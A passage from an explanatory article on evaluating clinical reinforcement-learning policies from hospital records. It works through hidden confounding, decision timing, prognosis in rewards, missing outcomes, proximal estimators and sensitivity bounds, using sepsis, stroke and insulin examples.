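Earlier doses contain some of the missing information, because a doctor who gave a lot of norepinephrine six hours ago probably had a reason. This may partly explain why the policies of Lu and colleagues changed so much when the state left out past treatments. But adding past doses to the state doesn't fully solve the problem. In the records, a high earlier dose suggests that a doctor was worried. Under the target policy, a computer would have chosen that dose from the recorded state alone, so the dose would not reflect anything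 else a doctor saw. A regression fitted to the records would still treat the high dose as a sign of hidden severity.

### Replaying individual patients

Oberst and Sontag used a simulated sepsis environment to show that offline evaluation can be too optimistic about a policy that rests on dangerous assumptions. To find such assumptions, they propose a method that estimates, for each recorded stay, what would have happened to the same patient under the new policy. The method then selects the stays where the total reward would have changed most for clinicians to review, ideally with the patient's chart.

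The method uses a structural causal model, in which the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the treatment and a random term u that stands for everything else:

next state = f(state, treatment, u)

The analyst first works out which values of u are consistent with what happened to the patient, then keeps those values and replays the stay with the new policy's treatments. The average reward over all the replayed stays equals the model's estimate of the policy's value, so the method divides that estimate into contributions from individual patients.

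An invented patient in this simulator has diabetes and dangerously low glucose. His heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen are normal on treatment, and the analyst's data leave out glucose and diabetes, so in the data he looks ready to go home. The learned policy stops his treatment, and the replay predicts a recovery because most recorded patients with those three normal readings recovered once treatment stopped. A doctor who opens his chart sees the glucose reading and knows the prediction is wrong. The replay and the overall estimate both come from a model without glucose, so they share the same flaw, but a doctor can recognize the mistake far more easily in one patient than in an average over thousands.

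A replay also depends on an assumption that no data can test. Suppose a patient could move to any of four states, with these chances under two treatments:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment given | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The patient received the first treatment and moved to state 2. Oberst and Sontag show that under the alternative, he would have moved to state 3 in one model with exactly these chances and to state 4 in another. The first result is odd because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves the chance of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag therefore use only models that satisfy counterfactual stability, a condition that rules out such results. The condition is sensible, but it comes from intuition about causes, not from the records. A replay is therefore more useful for choosing which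 charts doctors should read than for working out what would have happened to any one patient.

### Measurements taken after the dose

Sometimes the database contains the right measurement, but the analyst assigns it to the wrong moment. Suppose a man's MAP averages 67 over hours 0 to 4. At 4:15 it falls to 52, and at 4:30 a doctor starts norepinephrine. His next three readings are 64, 70 and 74. An analyst using four-hour windows averages the four readings from hours 4 to 8 to get 65, and records that he received norepinephrine in that window. In the next window his MAP averages 74.

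| | State before treatment | Treatment | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | MAP 52 at 4:15 | Norepinephrine from 4:30 | MAP 74 by 7:30 |
| State and treatment from the same window | 65 (hours 4–8) | Norepinephrine | 74 (hours 8–12) |
| State from the window before | 67 (hours 0–4) | Norepinephrine | 65 (hours 4–8) |

Many studies pair the state and treatment as in the second row. Three of the four readings averaged to get that 65 came after the drug was started, so the doctor could not have known them at 4:30. A policy used at the bedside could not have used that average then either, because it cannot be computed until hour 8.

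This pairing creates confounding even if the database is complete. Among patients in the state "MAP 65", the treated ones include men like this one, whose pressure had dropped to 52, while the untreated ones had a MAP of about 65 without help. Because the treated patients were sicker, the drug looks worse than it is, and a policy may learn to withhold it. The error can also lead to overtreatment. If norepinephrine raises many patients' average MAP within the window to 75, the data contain many patients with a MAP of 75 who received the drug and did well. A policy may then recommend the drug to patients whose MAP is 75 without it.

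Tang, Parbhoo, Wiens and Yao examined this timing error in a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers they investigated on reinforcement learning for sepsis, and they acknowledge having made it themselves. In their simulations, based on real clinical data, policies with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Those policies did not change simulated mortality, while policies with the timing corrected reduced it by 8–10%.

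It is unclear from the university's account whether that decrease is relative or in percentage points. Among patients with an 18% risk of death, a relative decrease would prevent one or two deaths per hundred, and an absolute decrease would prevent eight to ten. The larger figure, like the AI Clinician's estimated gain, would be hard to believe from a change in dosing. Under either reading, if the test data contain the same error as the training data, the policy's estimated value looks good and the evaluation does not reveal the error.

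To correct this, Tang and his co-authors propose shifting the treatments by one step, so that each is paired with the state from the previous window. This removes the later readings from the state, but it can create a different problem, as the last row of the table shows. The drop to 52 happened before the drug was given and was the reason for giving it, but it now appears among the results of treatment, so norepinephrine seems to have lowered the man's blood pressure from 67 to 65.

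Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens. They studied 12,238 patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston intensive-care database. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin and low readings followed by a reduction or a stop. In more than 70% of these pairs, the reading and the change in dose fell in the same window, so the reading that prompted the change appeared to be part of its result.

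Shorter windows help only partly, because staff respond quickly. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes, and a gap that long crosses a boundary between one-hour windows about 23% of the time (14 ÷ 60) and between four-hour windows about 6% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reading and the response fall in the same window and their order is reversed. Averaging also hides short episodes of very low or very high glucose, and it can merge several dose changes into one.

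The team then used a simulator with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes to test how this affects evaluation. The simulated clinician changed the insulin dose at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Policies trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. The averaged data already took the state from the preceding window, but that correction was not enough. When Frost and colleagues applied FQE to the averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With the original timing, its predictions for the two more advanced learning algorithms were reasonably accurate.

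Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real time of each decision. If Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in between, the analyst fits

Q(s, a) = predicted [ r + γ^Δt × V(s′) ]

where V(s′) is the value of the state at the next decision. This is a semi-Markov decision process, which allows decisions to come at uneven intervals. The method is promising, but its test was easier than intensive care in one respect. The simulated decision times were random, whereas real staff check on a patient more often when they are worried. The timing of decisions may therefore reflect hidden severity as well.

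### A reward that reflects how sick the patient already was

Recorded severity can also distort an evaluation if the reward depends on it. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) discusses a sepsis reward that penalized both high SOFA scores and increases in them. Under such a reward, a patient who arrives with a score of 14 receives large penalties whatever the doctors do. Doctors had treated such patients aggressively, so aggressive treatment was associated with low rewards. This helps explain why the learned policy recommended less treatment for them.

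Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, looks for a similar effect in a Korean stroke registry. The preprint covers 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals from 2018 onward. A policy chose among six treatment options, mostly drugs against clotting with or without a statin, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main reward came from the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) after three months, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death:

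r = −mRS/6 − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the mRS was 0 or 1

A second version of the reward also subtracted 0.2 at the first step if the patient's neurological score worsened by at least 4 points within 72 hours. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients, so Rhee rejected importance sampling and relied on FQE. With the second reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the clinicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

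Rhee then removed predicted prognosis from the reward, a step known as residualization. A model first predicted each patient's mRS from 743 baseline features, none of which described treatment in hospital. Each prediction came from a version of the model trained on other patients, so the model could not simply memorize the outcome. The predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in mRS. The new final reward was

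r = −(actual mRS − predicted mRS)/6

Suppose a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted mRS of 5 and an actual mRS of 4, while a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted and actual mRS of 1. If the reward is −mRS/6 alone, the first patient gets −0.67 and the second gets −0.17. After residualization, the first gets +0.17 for doing better than expected and the second gets 0. Rhee also residualized early deterioration by subtracting its predicted probability.

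| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis removed from final mRS, no deterioration penalty | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Prognosis removed from mRS and deterioration | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
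| mRS after one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
| One-year mRS with prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

The apparent gain of +0.0101 was statistically convincing but would make little difference to patients. One mRS point is worth 0.167 on this scale, so the gain is about 6% of a point.

The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, did not reveal the problem. It is the strength of association, as a risk ratio, that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the +0.0101 gain was 18.37, which looks very reassuring. Rhee argues that the check failed because it concerns factors outside the data, while this severity was part of the reward. A simpler reason to distrust the figure is that the paper gets the risk ratio by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential of the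 result, so even a trivial gain would have an enormous E-value if the estimate were precise enough.

Rhee concludes that severity in the reward produced the apparent improvement. That is possible, but residualization alone should not change how two fixed policies compare. As with a potential-based reward, the subtracted term depends only on the patient's condition at the start, so it cancels out of the true difference between the policies. Rhee says the guarantees for potential-based rewards don't hold when the reward contains confounding, but confounding does not affect this cancellation.

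Something else must therefore explain the fall in the estimated gain. FQE may not have adjusted fully for severity, in which case the learned policy received credit for choosing treatments that clinicians had mostly given to milder cases. Residualization would remove much of that error, which would support Rhee's diagnosis. But the new reward also drops the separate terms for death and good recovery. The policy seems to have changed as well, because the effective sample size, which depends on the policy's choices and not on the reward itself, was 2.5% with the residualized reward. The one-year comparison is cleaner in one respect, because the two final rewards differ only in whether they subtract the average mRS or each patient's predicted mRS.

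Such small estimates are also unstable. When Rhee removed prognosis from the final mRS but kept the original deterioration penalty, the estimated gain fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065. When Rhee removed predicted deterioration as well, it rose to +0.0025. An evaluation that changes sign between reasonable versions of the reward is weak evidence that a policy helps, whatever the reason for the changes.

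Residualization can also remove some real benefit, because the model learned from patients who had received treatment. Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27% of the benefit; correcting for a loss that large would raise the +0.0033 to about +0.0045. The paper presents the method as a diagnostic test, not a way to estimate the treatment effect. A full version would also subtract each patient's predicted treatment, but Rhee left that step out because nearly everyone received a statin. The study has one author, who works at a company, and uses one registry of specialist hospitals that follow guidelines closely. Other groups would need to repeat the test elsewhere to establish how common the problem is.

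### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The stroke registry also lacked the 24-hour neurological score for about 80% of patients. The standard reward gave these patients zero for that step, the same value it would give a patient with no reward there. This would do little harm if the scores were missing at random, but hospitals often have a reason for measuring one patient and not another.

Suppose 100 patients receive a drug, and the reward is the fall in SOFA score by the next morning. Half of them improve by 2 points and half get worse by 2, so the true average is zero. But half of those who improve leave intensive care before the morning blood test. The data then contain 25 patients with +2 and 50 with −2, for an average of −0.67. The drug looks harmful because some of the patients who did well left before their scores were recorded. A policy that got more of these patients out early would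 look even worse.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of missing data. Missing data are ignorable if the information already on record fully explains why they are missing, for example if staff decide on discharge only from readings in the database. Ordinary estimators can then remain valid. Missing data are nonignorable if the chance that a reward is missing depends on the reward itself or on the next state, even after accounting for the record so far. This happens, for example, if the chance of a patient leaving depends on an improvement that the database does not show. Evaluators cannot tell from the records alone which case applies, so they have to judge from knowledge of the hospital.

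Wang and colleagues correct for nonignorable gaps by weighting each observed step by one divided by the probability of observing it. In the example, patients who improved have a 50% chance of having a morning test, so each of the 25 on record counts twice and the average returns to zero. That probability is hard to estimate because the data do not show how many patients with missing scores had improved.

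The method requires a shadow variable, which is a measurement related to the missing reward. Among patients with the same reward and history, this measurement must be unrelated to whether the reward is missing. The method also assumes that the chance of dropping out depends on the past only through the current state, treatment, reward and next state. Its main form covers patients who drop out and do not return.

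Wang and colleagues point out that the patients who died in the AI Clinician's sepsis data had higher SOFA scores and shorter records, and warn that ignoring this can lead analysts to underestimate a treatment's effect on SOFA. Their method estimates what the value would be if no data were missing. This makes sense for a patient who went home, because he still has a SOFA score even if nobody measures it, but a patient who died on day 2 has no SOFA score on day 3. The designer has to decide how bad death is compared with organ failure, and no statistical correction can recover that from the data. Wang and colleagues criticize the usual practice of adding a large penalty, such as −10 or −100, because the result depends heavily on its size. For deaths, though, a penalty at least makes the value judgment explicit.

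In other cases the patient stays in the data but the outcome is missing. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of people with chronic illness who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire when their symptoms worsen, while their laboratory results continue to reach the database. The team uses the next recorded state as the shadow variable, so the analyst does not have to find a separate one. A bridge function b turns that state into an estimate of the missing reward, and it has to be right on average for every true reward:

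E[ b(state, treatment, next state) | reward, state, treatment ] = reward

An invented example with a good outcome scored 1 and a bad one scored 0 shows how this works. Suppose the next laboratory result is normal for 90% of patients with a good outcome and 30% of those with a bad one. The condition then gives two equations:

0.9 × b(normal) + 0.1 × b(abnormal) = 1

0.3 × b(normal) + 0.7 × b(abnormal) = 0

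The solution is b(normal) = 1.17 and b(abnormal) = −0.5. Neither value is a possible outcome for a real patient, but their average across patients is correct. Suppose 120 of 200 patients have a good outcome, a true rate of 60%, and the questionnaire is returned by 90 of these patients and 20 of the 80 with bad outcomes. Among the patients who returned it, 82% did well. Of the 90 who did not, 45 have a normal result and 45 an abnormal one, so the bridge function gives them a total of 30 good outcomes. Adding these to the 90 recorded gives 120, the true number.

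This works because the analyst can learn the 90% and the 30% from patients who returned the questionnaire. Wei and colleagues have to assume that the same percentages hold for patients who did not. The assumption fails if something about the next state keeps the outcome from being recorded, as when a sudden hospital admission makes a patient miss the questionnaire. The next state must also distinguish between different rewards. If normal results were equally common after good and bad outcomes, the two equations would have no solution. Finally, every kind of outcome must have some chance of being recorded and some chance of being missing.

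Two further assumptions limit the method in intensive care. It requires the next state even when the reward is missing, so it does not handle patients who leave the database or die. The theory also requires the target policy's treatment probabilities to approach the clinicians' at later steps, so that the importance weights stay bounded. A policy that always gives a treatment clinicians choose 20% of the time has a probability ratio of 5 at every step, which violates this condition. Wei and colleagues report strong results in simulations and on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, but these results cannot confirm that the assumptions hold for unobserved outcomes.

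Missing measurements are more dangerous when a policy also decides which tests to order. Riachi and colleagues warn that such a policy could avoid blood tests that might show a worsening infection, because a bad result would lower its reward. For example, if the reward counts a missing lactate measurement as zero change, the policy can avoid the penalty for rising lactate by never ordering the test. Skipping the test would not improve the patient's condition, and it would leave less evidence in the record that anything was wrong.

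## Can an evaluation correct for, or bound, what was never recorded?

An analyst who suspects that doctors acted on unrecorded information has two options. If the database contains indirect measurements of the hidden condition, these may be enough to recover the policy's true value. Otherwise, the analyst can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden condition influenced treatment, and calculate every policy value consistent with the data and that limit. Both approaches address the error Vₛ − V, and both need an assumption that the analyst cannot confirm from the records.

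### Two rough readings of one hidden condition

In the earlier example, 1,000 hypothetical patients have the same recorded state, but half of them have severe shock that is missing from the database. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the others. The standard estimates therefore put the death rate at 33.6% if everyone receives the drug and 18% if nobody does, when the true rates are 24% and 30%.

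Suppose the database also contains two readings of capillary refill time, one from the emergency department and one from intensive care. The first is slow in 75% of the severe cases and 25% of the others, and the second is slow in 80% and 20%. Adding both readings to the state changes the estimates to 29.7% and 22.9%, which are still in the wrong order because patients with identical readings can differ in severity.

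A better method looks for a function h of the second reading that gives the right death rate, on average, at each level of severity. For treated patients, it has to satisfy

0.8 × h(slow) + 0.2 × h(normal) = 0.40

0.2 × h(slow) + 0.8 × h(normal) = 0.08

The analyst cannot write down these equations, because nobody recorded severity. But the first reading divides the treated patients into two groups with different proportions of severe cases:

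| First reading | Treated patients | Second reading slow | Second reading normal | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 325 | 245 | 80 | 122 |
| Normal | 175 | 95 | 80 | 46 |

The same function has to give the right number of deaths in both groups:

245 × h(slow) + 80 × h(normal) = 122

95 × h(slow) + 80 × h(normal) = 46

These equations use only recorded numbers and have the same solution as the first pair, h(slow) = 0.507 and h(normal) = −0.027. The second reading is slow in half of all 1,000 patients, so the average of h is 24%, the true death rate if everyone is treated. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 30%. The function h is a bridge function, which Wei and colleagues use to fill in missing outcomes.

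The calculation works only if the two readings are related to each other through severity alone. In symbols, with Z for the first reading, W for the second, A for the treatment, U for the hidden severity and Y(a) for the outcome under treatment a,

(Z, A) is independent of (W, Y(a)), given U

This fails if doctors start the drug because of the second reading itself. It also fails if some patients have poor circulation in their fingers for reasons unrelated to shock, since that would make both readings slow.

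### Using the patient's own history

A hospital stay can supply the two readings without any extra tests. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, use earlier and later observations as two views of the same hidden state. They believe theirs is the first result of this kind for partially observed decision processes. For each step t of a stay, their method calculates a matrix

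Mₜ = P(Oₜ | aₜ, Oₜ₋₁)⁻¹ × P(Oₜ, oₜ₋₁ | aₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₂)

A capital O stands for all possible observations, and a small o for the one staff made. Inverting the first matrix simultaneously solves many pairs of equations like those above. For each possible stay, the method multiplies these matrices from step to step, together with the target policy's treatment probabilities. It then adds up the results over all possible stays to get the expected reward.

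The method works only if the inverse exists. With a yes-or-no observation, this means the previous observation must change the probability of the next one, whichever treatment the patient receives. If the hidden condition varied at random from step to step, the previous observation would contain no information about its current value, and the method would fail.

Even when the inverse exists, estimating it takes a lot of data. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, the matrices would contain about 14 million probabilities, but the 17,083 MIMIC-III stays provide only about 240,000 steps. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also propose a version that separates the hidden part of the state from the recorded part. Its matrices need only one row and one column for each possible value of the hidden part, so if that part were severity with two levels, they would be two-by-two.

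They tested this version on simulated patients whose doctors were influenced by their own mood and by how well the patient looked. The simulated data included rough measurements of both, such as an analyst might get from the wording of clinical notes. A number between 0 and 1 set how strongly these hidden factors affected treatment and reward. In a typical setting, the method's estimate stayed accurate across the whole range, while importance sampling wrongly ranked the new policy above existing care once the number exceeded 0.3. The team also searched for settings where the method had less of an advantage. In one, its estimates became erratic under strong confounding because the matrices it had to invert were close to having no inverse. Each test used ten million stays of four steps, far more than any hospital has.

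### Proximal evaluation

Bennett and Kallus extend the approach to continuous measurements and give it an estimator with better statistical properties. Their method, proximal reinforcement learning, uses two bridge functions at each step. Let m be 1 if the clinicians gave the treatment that the target policy would give, and 0 if they did not. The outcome bridge h and the action bridge q satisfy

E[ h(W, a) | U, a ] = E[ m × Y | U, a ]

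E[ q(Z, a) | U, a ] = 1 / P(a | U)

The outcome bridge serves the same purpose as the predicted value in FQE. The action bridge serves as an importance weight, even though clinicians' true treatment probabilities depend on something the analyst cannot see. In the refill example, q for treated patients is −0.625 after a slow first reading and 6.875 after a normal one. Weighting the deaths by these numbers gives 122 × (−0.625) + 46 × 6.875 = 240 per thousand, again 24%. An individual weight can be negative because, as with Wei and colleagues' bridge function, only the average has to make sense.

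The estimator combines the two functions in the same way as a doubly robust estimator, and works backwards from the last step. If Yₜ is the estimated total reward from step t onwards, then

Yₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + γ [ sum over a of hₜ(Wₜ, a) + qₜ(Zₜ, aₜ) × ( mₜYₜ − hₜ(Wₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Bridge functions do not always exist. When there are finitely many hidden states and observations, and the two readings are the previous and current observations, the outcome bridge has to satisfy one equation for each hidden state s:

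sum over o of P(o | s) × h(o, a) = E[ m × Y | s, a ]

There is one unknown for each possible observation. A solution always exists if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states and the matrix of probabilities P(o | s) has full rank. Full rank means that no hidden state's pattern of observations is a mixture of the patterns from other states. For the action bridge, the matrix that relates each hidden state to the one before it also needs full rank.

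Narrowly meeting the rank condition does not help much. If the second refill reading were slow in 55% of severe cases and 45% of the others, the matrix would still have full rank, but h(slow) would be 1.84 and h(normal) would be −1.36. Small sampling errors would then produce large errors in the estimate.

The choice of readings also limits which policies the method can evaluate. If the readings are the previous and current observations, the target policy can use only the current one. To evaluate a policy that uses the recent past, the analyst has to take the first reading from further back, where it is likely to be less closely related to the second. The analyst could also split the current observation in two and withhold one part from the policy, such as a test that is in the old records but would not be available at the bedside.

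### The sepsis experiment

Bennett and Kallus tested the method in their adapted version of the sepsis simulator, which gives rewards for vital signs in a safe range. To create confounding, they hid the diabetes status of 25% of patients, who then appeared in the data as non-diabetic. The simulated clinicians had access to everyone's true status. At each step they followed the best possible policy with probability 0.9 and otherwise chose one of the eight treatments at random.

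The new policy came from 10,000 recorded stays of three steps each. A learning algorithm treated the incomplete observations as the full state and calculated the best treatment for each. The policy's true value was −2.275, while existing care was worth −1.799, so adopting the policy would have made patients worse off. The team then generated 10,000 new stays, estimated the policy's value from them, and repeated this 50 times:

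| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error | Correctly judged the policy worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, observations treated as the full state | −1.261 | 0.054 | 1.015 | 0% |
| Proximal, best fixed tuning | −2.370 | 0.597 | 0.599 | 82% |
| Proximal, automatic tuning | −2.459 | 0.182 | 0.258 | 100% |

The standard model's estimates were wrong every time, but they varied so little that an analyst who looked only at their spread would have had no reason to doubt them.

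The proximal method depends on settings that control how it fits the bridge functions, and finding the best ones requires comparing the estimates with the true value. The automatic procedure avoids this by running the method with 81 settings, discarding estimates outside the range of observed rewards, and taking the median of the rest. This worked better than the best single setting because most settings gave either a fairly accurate estimate or an absurd one.

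The perfect score is weak evidence for the method because the experiment evaluated only one new policy, which was worse than existing care. A method that rejected every policy would also have scored 100%. The automatic estimates were too low by 0.184 on average, about seven times what chance would explain over 50 repetitions. With the same bias, a policy 0.1 better than existing care would usually have looked worse.

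The simulator also fails the rank condition, since it has 2,880 hidden states and only 1,440 possible observations. A diagnosis hidden at the first step stays hidden for the whole stay, so a patient with hidden diabetes and a patient without diabetes can have identical readings at every step the method uses. If their expected outcomes differ, no outcome bridge can be right for both. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't invalidate the result, but the theory doesn't explain why the method did so well here.

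The experiment does not test the reward, because the safe-range reward is the true goal by definition in this simulator, so V − B is zero. Hiding the diabetes status removes information only from the state, and the proximal method corrects only for that missing information. On hospital records, the method could at best give an accurate estimate of how many vital signs a policy would keep in range. The invented patient A, who died after three days of normal readings, would still count as a success.

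The amount of data required is another obstacle. Bennett and Kallus report that their estimates can vary widely even in a simple problem with three hidden states and about 1,000 stays. A typical stay in sepsis research has four or five times as many steps as a stay in their experiment, and the hidden conditions are far more varied than one missing diagnosis.

### Assuming a limit on the confounding

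When no suitable readings exist, an analyst can ask how wrong the estimate might be. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, measure the strength of confounding by its effect on the odds of treatment. Take two patients with the same recorded history h but different hidden conditions u and u′. For any two treatments a and a′, the assumption is

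[ μ(a | h, u) / μ(a′ | h, u) ] ÷ [ μ(a | h, u′) / μ(a′ | h, u′) ] ≤ Γ

where μ is the clinicians' probability of giving a treatment. If Γ is 1, the hidden condition has no influence on treatment. If Γ is 2, it can at most double the odds.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) instead compares the odds of treatment for a given hidden condition with the overall odds in the recorded state. The two definitions give different values of Γ. In the hypothetical group, doctors treat severe cases at odds of 4 to 1 and the others at 1 to 4, so Γ is 16 by the first definition. The overall odds are 1 to 1, so Γ is 4 by the second. Anyone who reads that a result holds up to a certain Γ needs to know which definition the analyst used.

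With the second definition, if clinicians gave a treatment to a fraction e of similar patients, each treated patient may count for as little as e + (1 − e)/Γ patients or as many as e + (1 − e)Γ, provided that the average stays at 1. When e is one half and Γ is 1.5, the limits are 0.83 and 1.25. The lowest possible death rate comes from giving the smallest weight to the patients who died. For treating everybody, that is 33.6% × 0.83 = 28%. The same reasoning gives the other limits:

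| Assumed Γ | Deaths if nobody is treated | Deaths if everybody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 18.0% | 33.6% |
| 1.5 | 15.0–22.5% | 28.0–42.0% |
| 4 (the true strength) | 11.3–45.0% | 21.0–58.5% |
| True death rate | 30.0% | 24.0% |

With Γ set to 4, both ranges contain the truth, but they overlap so much that the analyst cannot tell which policy is better. The ranges begin to overlap when Γ reaches about 1.87. An analyst who was sure that hidden knowledge never changed the odds by more than a factor of 1.5 would set Γ to 1.5, get two narrow ranges that don't overlap, and reach the confident and harmful conclusion that the worse policy is better.

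### Why small biases compound

Those ranges are for a single decision. For an 18-step stay, importance sampling multiplies 18 ratios, so their errors multiply too. If each ratio may be wrong by a factor of 1.5, a patient's weight may be wrong by a factor of

1.5¹⁸ ≈ 1,478

in either direction. Limits this wide allow almost any death rate. A Γ of 1.5 brings the error at each step close to this factor when clinicians rarely gave the treatment. If they gave it half the time, the factor is at most 1.25 per step, which still comes to about 55 over the stay.

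A real confounder is unlikely to bias the results in the worst direction at every step for every patient, but an example in Namkoong and colleagues shows that even moderate confounding can badly mislead an evaluation. Suppose half the patients have a good outlook and will survive, the other half will die, and a drug has no effect on either group. At each step, doctors give the drug to 55% of the patients with a good outlook and 45% of the rest, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.5. Each time a patient receives the drug, the odds that the patient has a good outlook rise by a factor of about 1.22. After 18 doses, they are 1.5⁹ to 1, or about 38 to 1. Even with unlimited records, an evaluation would estimate 97% survival if the drug is always given and 3% if it never is, although the true rate is 50% in both cases.

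### Limiting the confounding to one decision

Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden information influenced only one decision, at a known step. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics. A patient may arrive in the emergency department with undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay both the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics. They assume that trained staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. The weight is therefore uncertain by a single factor of Γ, no matter how long the patient stays.

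Even so, a crude calculation loses most of this advantage. It divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. Suppose doctors treat half the patients, and 80% of those treated survive. With survival counted as 1, death as 0, and Γ set to 2, the crude lower bound on the survival rate if everyone is treated is 40%. This bound is far too low because the calculation halves the survivors' weight without giving the lost weight to any other patients.

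The improved method requires the weights to keep an average of 1. It needs only a regression with an uneven penalty, which counts the squared error Γ times as heavily when the prediction is above the actual return. In the example, the prediction f for patients who did not get the treatment then solves

0.8 × (1 − f) = 2 × 0.2 × f

which gives f = 67%. The treated half had 80% survival, so the lower bound for everyone is the average of 80% and 67%, or about 73%.

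The team tested this in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with stays of up to five steps and a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. They compared a policy that starts with antibiotics to one that doesn't, with both making the best possible decisions afterwards. In the simulated records, patients whose illness was about to take a good turn were more likely to receive antibiotics at the first step. With a true Γ of 5, 69% of these patients received them, compared with 31% of the others. Under the improved bounds, starting with antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, whereas the crude bounds for the two policies overlapped once the assumed Γ reached 1.75. However, an ordinary evaluation would also have ranked the policies correctly, because antibiotics really were better in this simulation and the confounding exaggerated their advantage.

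A second experiment simulated children with autism who speak very little and compared two policies for helping them communicate. The first policy started with a therapist and added a speech-generating device at week 12 for children who were slow to respond. The second used the device from the start. Clinicians' unrecorded impressions influenced who received the device at week 12. In the more dangerous version of the experiment, the first policy was worse, but the ordinary estimate ranked it higher. With Γ set to its true value of 2, the lower bound showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the first policy was better, and the method could confirm this for any Γ up to 4.2.

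The one-decision assumption does not suit most policies for fluid and vasopressors, because doctors see the patient before every change of dose. An analyst can instead ask the narrower question of what would happen if a policy set only the first dose and doctors then treated the patient as usual. The analyst does not need to reweight anything after the first step, so whatever the doctors know later is part of usual care. The method also needs good overlap, and the team found estimation difficult beyond ten steps. Allowing hidden factors to influence even two to five decisions creates a much harder optimization problem, which the method does not solve.

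### Bounds for longer stays

Kallus and Zhou avoid multiplying weights across steps by working with how often patients are in each state over the long run. Let w(s) be the frequency of state s under the target policy divided by its frequency under the clinicians' policy. These ratios have to agree with each other:

w(s′) = E[ π(a | s) × w(s) / μ(a | s, u) | next state is s′ ]

The analyst doesn't know μ(a | s, u), but the assumed Γ limits its possible values. The method searches for the highest and lowest policy values that any permitted μ can produce. In principle, these bounds are as narrow as the assumptions allow.

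The method assumes that earlier treatment does not affect the hidden factor. This may be reasonable for a patient's income or attitude to risk, or for a factor that varies at random from step to step, but not for severity of shock, which treatment is meant to change. The theory also describes a process that continues indefinitely, whereas stays in intensive care end in discharge or death. Kallus and Zhou tested the bounds on a two-state random walk and a nine-square grid. They advise using such analyses to guide further data collection or a trial, not to replace a trial.

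Worst-case reasoning can also be built into FQE. At each step, a robust version replaces the usual average with the lowest weighted average that Γ allows:

Qₜ(s, a) = lowest average of [ weight × ( rₜ + γVₜ₊₁(s′) ) ]

The weights have the same limits as before and average 1, and Vₜ₊₁ is the worst-case value from the next step onwards. This recursion is valid if the hidden factors are new at each step. If the same hidden severity persists, the past and future are still related after accounting for the recorded state, and the calculation can miss part of the bias.

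The losses add up from step to step instead of multiplying, but they can still be large. Suppose clinicians give the recommended treatment to 20% of similar patients, and half of those treated then move to states worth 80 points and half to states worth 34. With Γ at 1.1, the worst-case average is 55.3 instead of 57, a loss of about 1.7 points. As noted earlier, an error of that size at each of 18 steps adds up to the AI Clinician's whole estimated advantage over clinicians, so under these invented numbers, hidden information that changed the odds of treatment by only 10% at each step could account for that advantage.

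### Choosing a believable strength

The bounds depend heavily on Γ, which cannot be estimated from the records. Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with experts, such as the doctors who make the decisions. Few doctors think in odds ratios, so it helps to convert Γ into treatment rates. By their definition, a Γ of 2 could mean that doctors treat 59% of the patients who worry them and 41% of the others with the same recorded state. A Γ of 5 could mean 69% and 31%.

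The analyst can also avoid choosing Γ in advance by reporting the value at which the conclusion changes, which statisticians call the design sensitivity. Readers can then judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. For the hypothetical group, that value is 1.87 by Kallus and Zhou's definition, and a doctor who knew how strongly severe shock influences treatment would see that this is too low to be reassuring.

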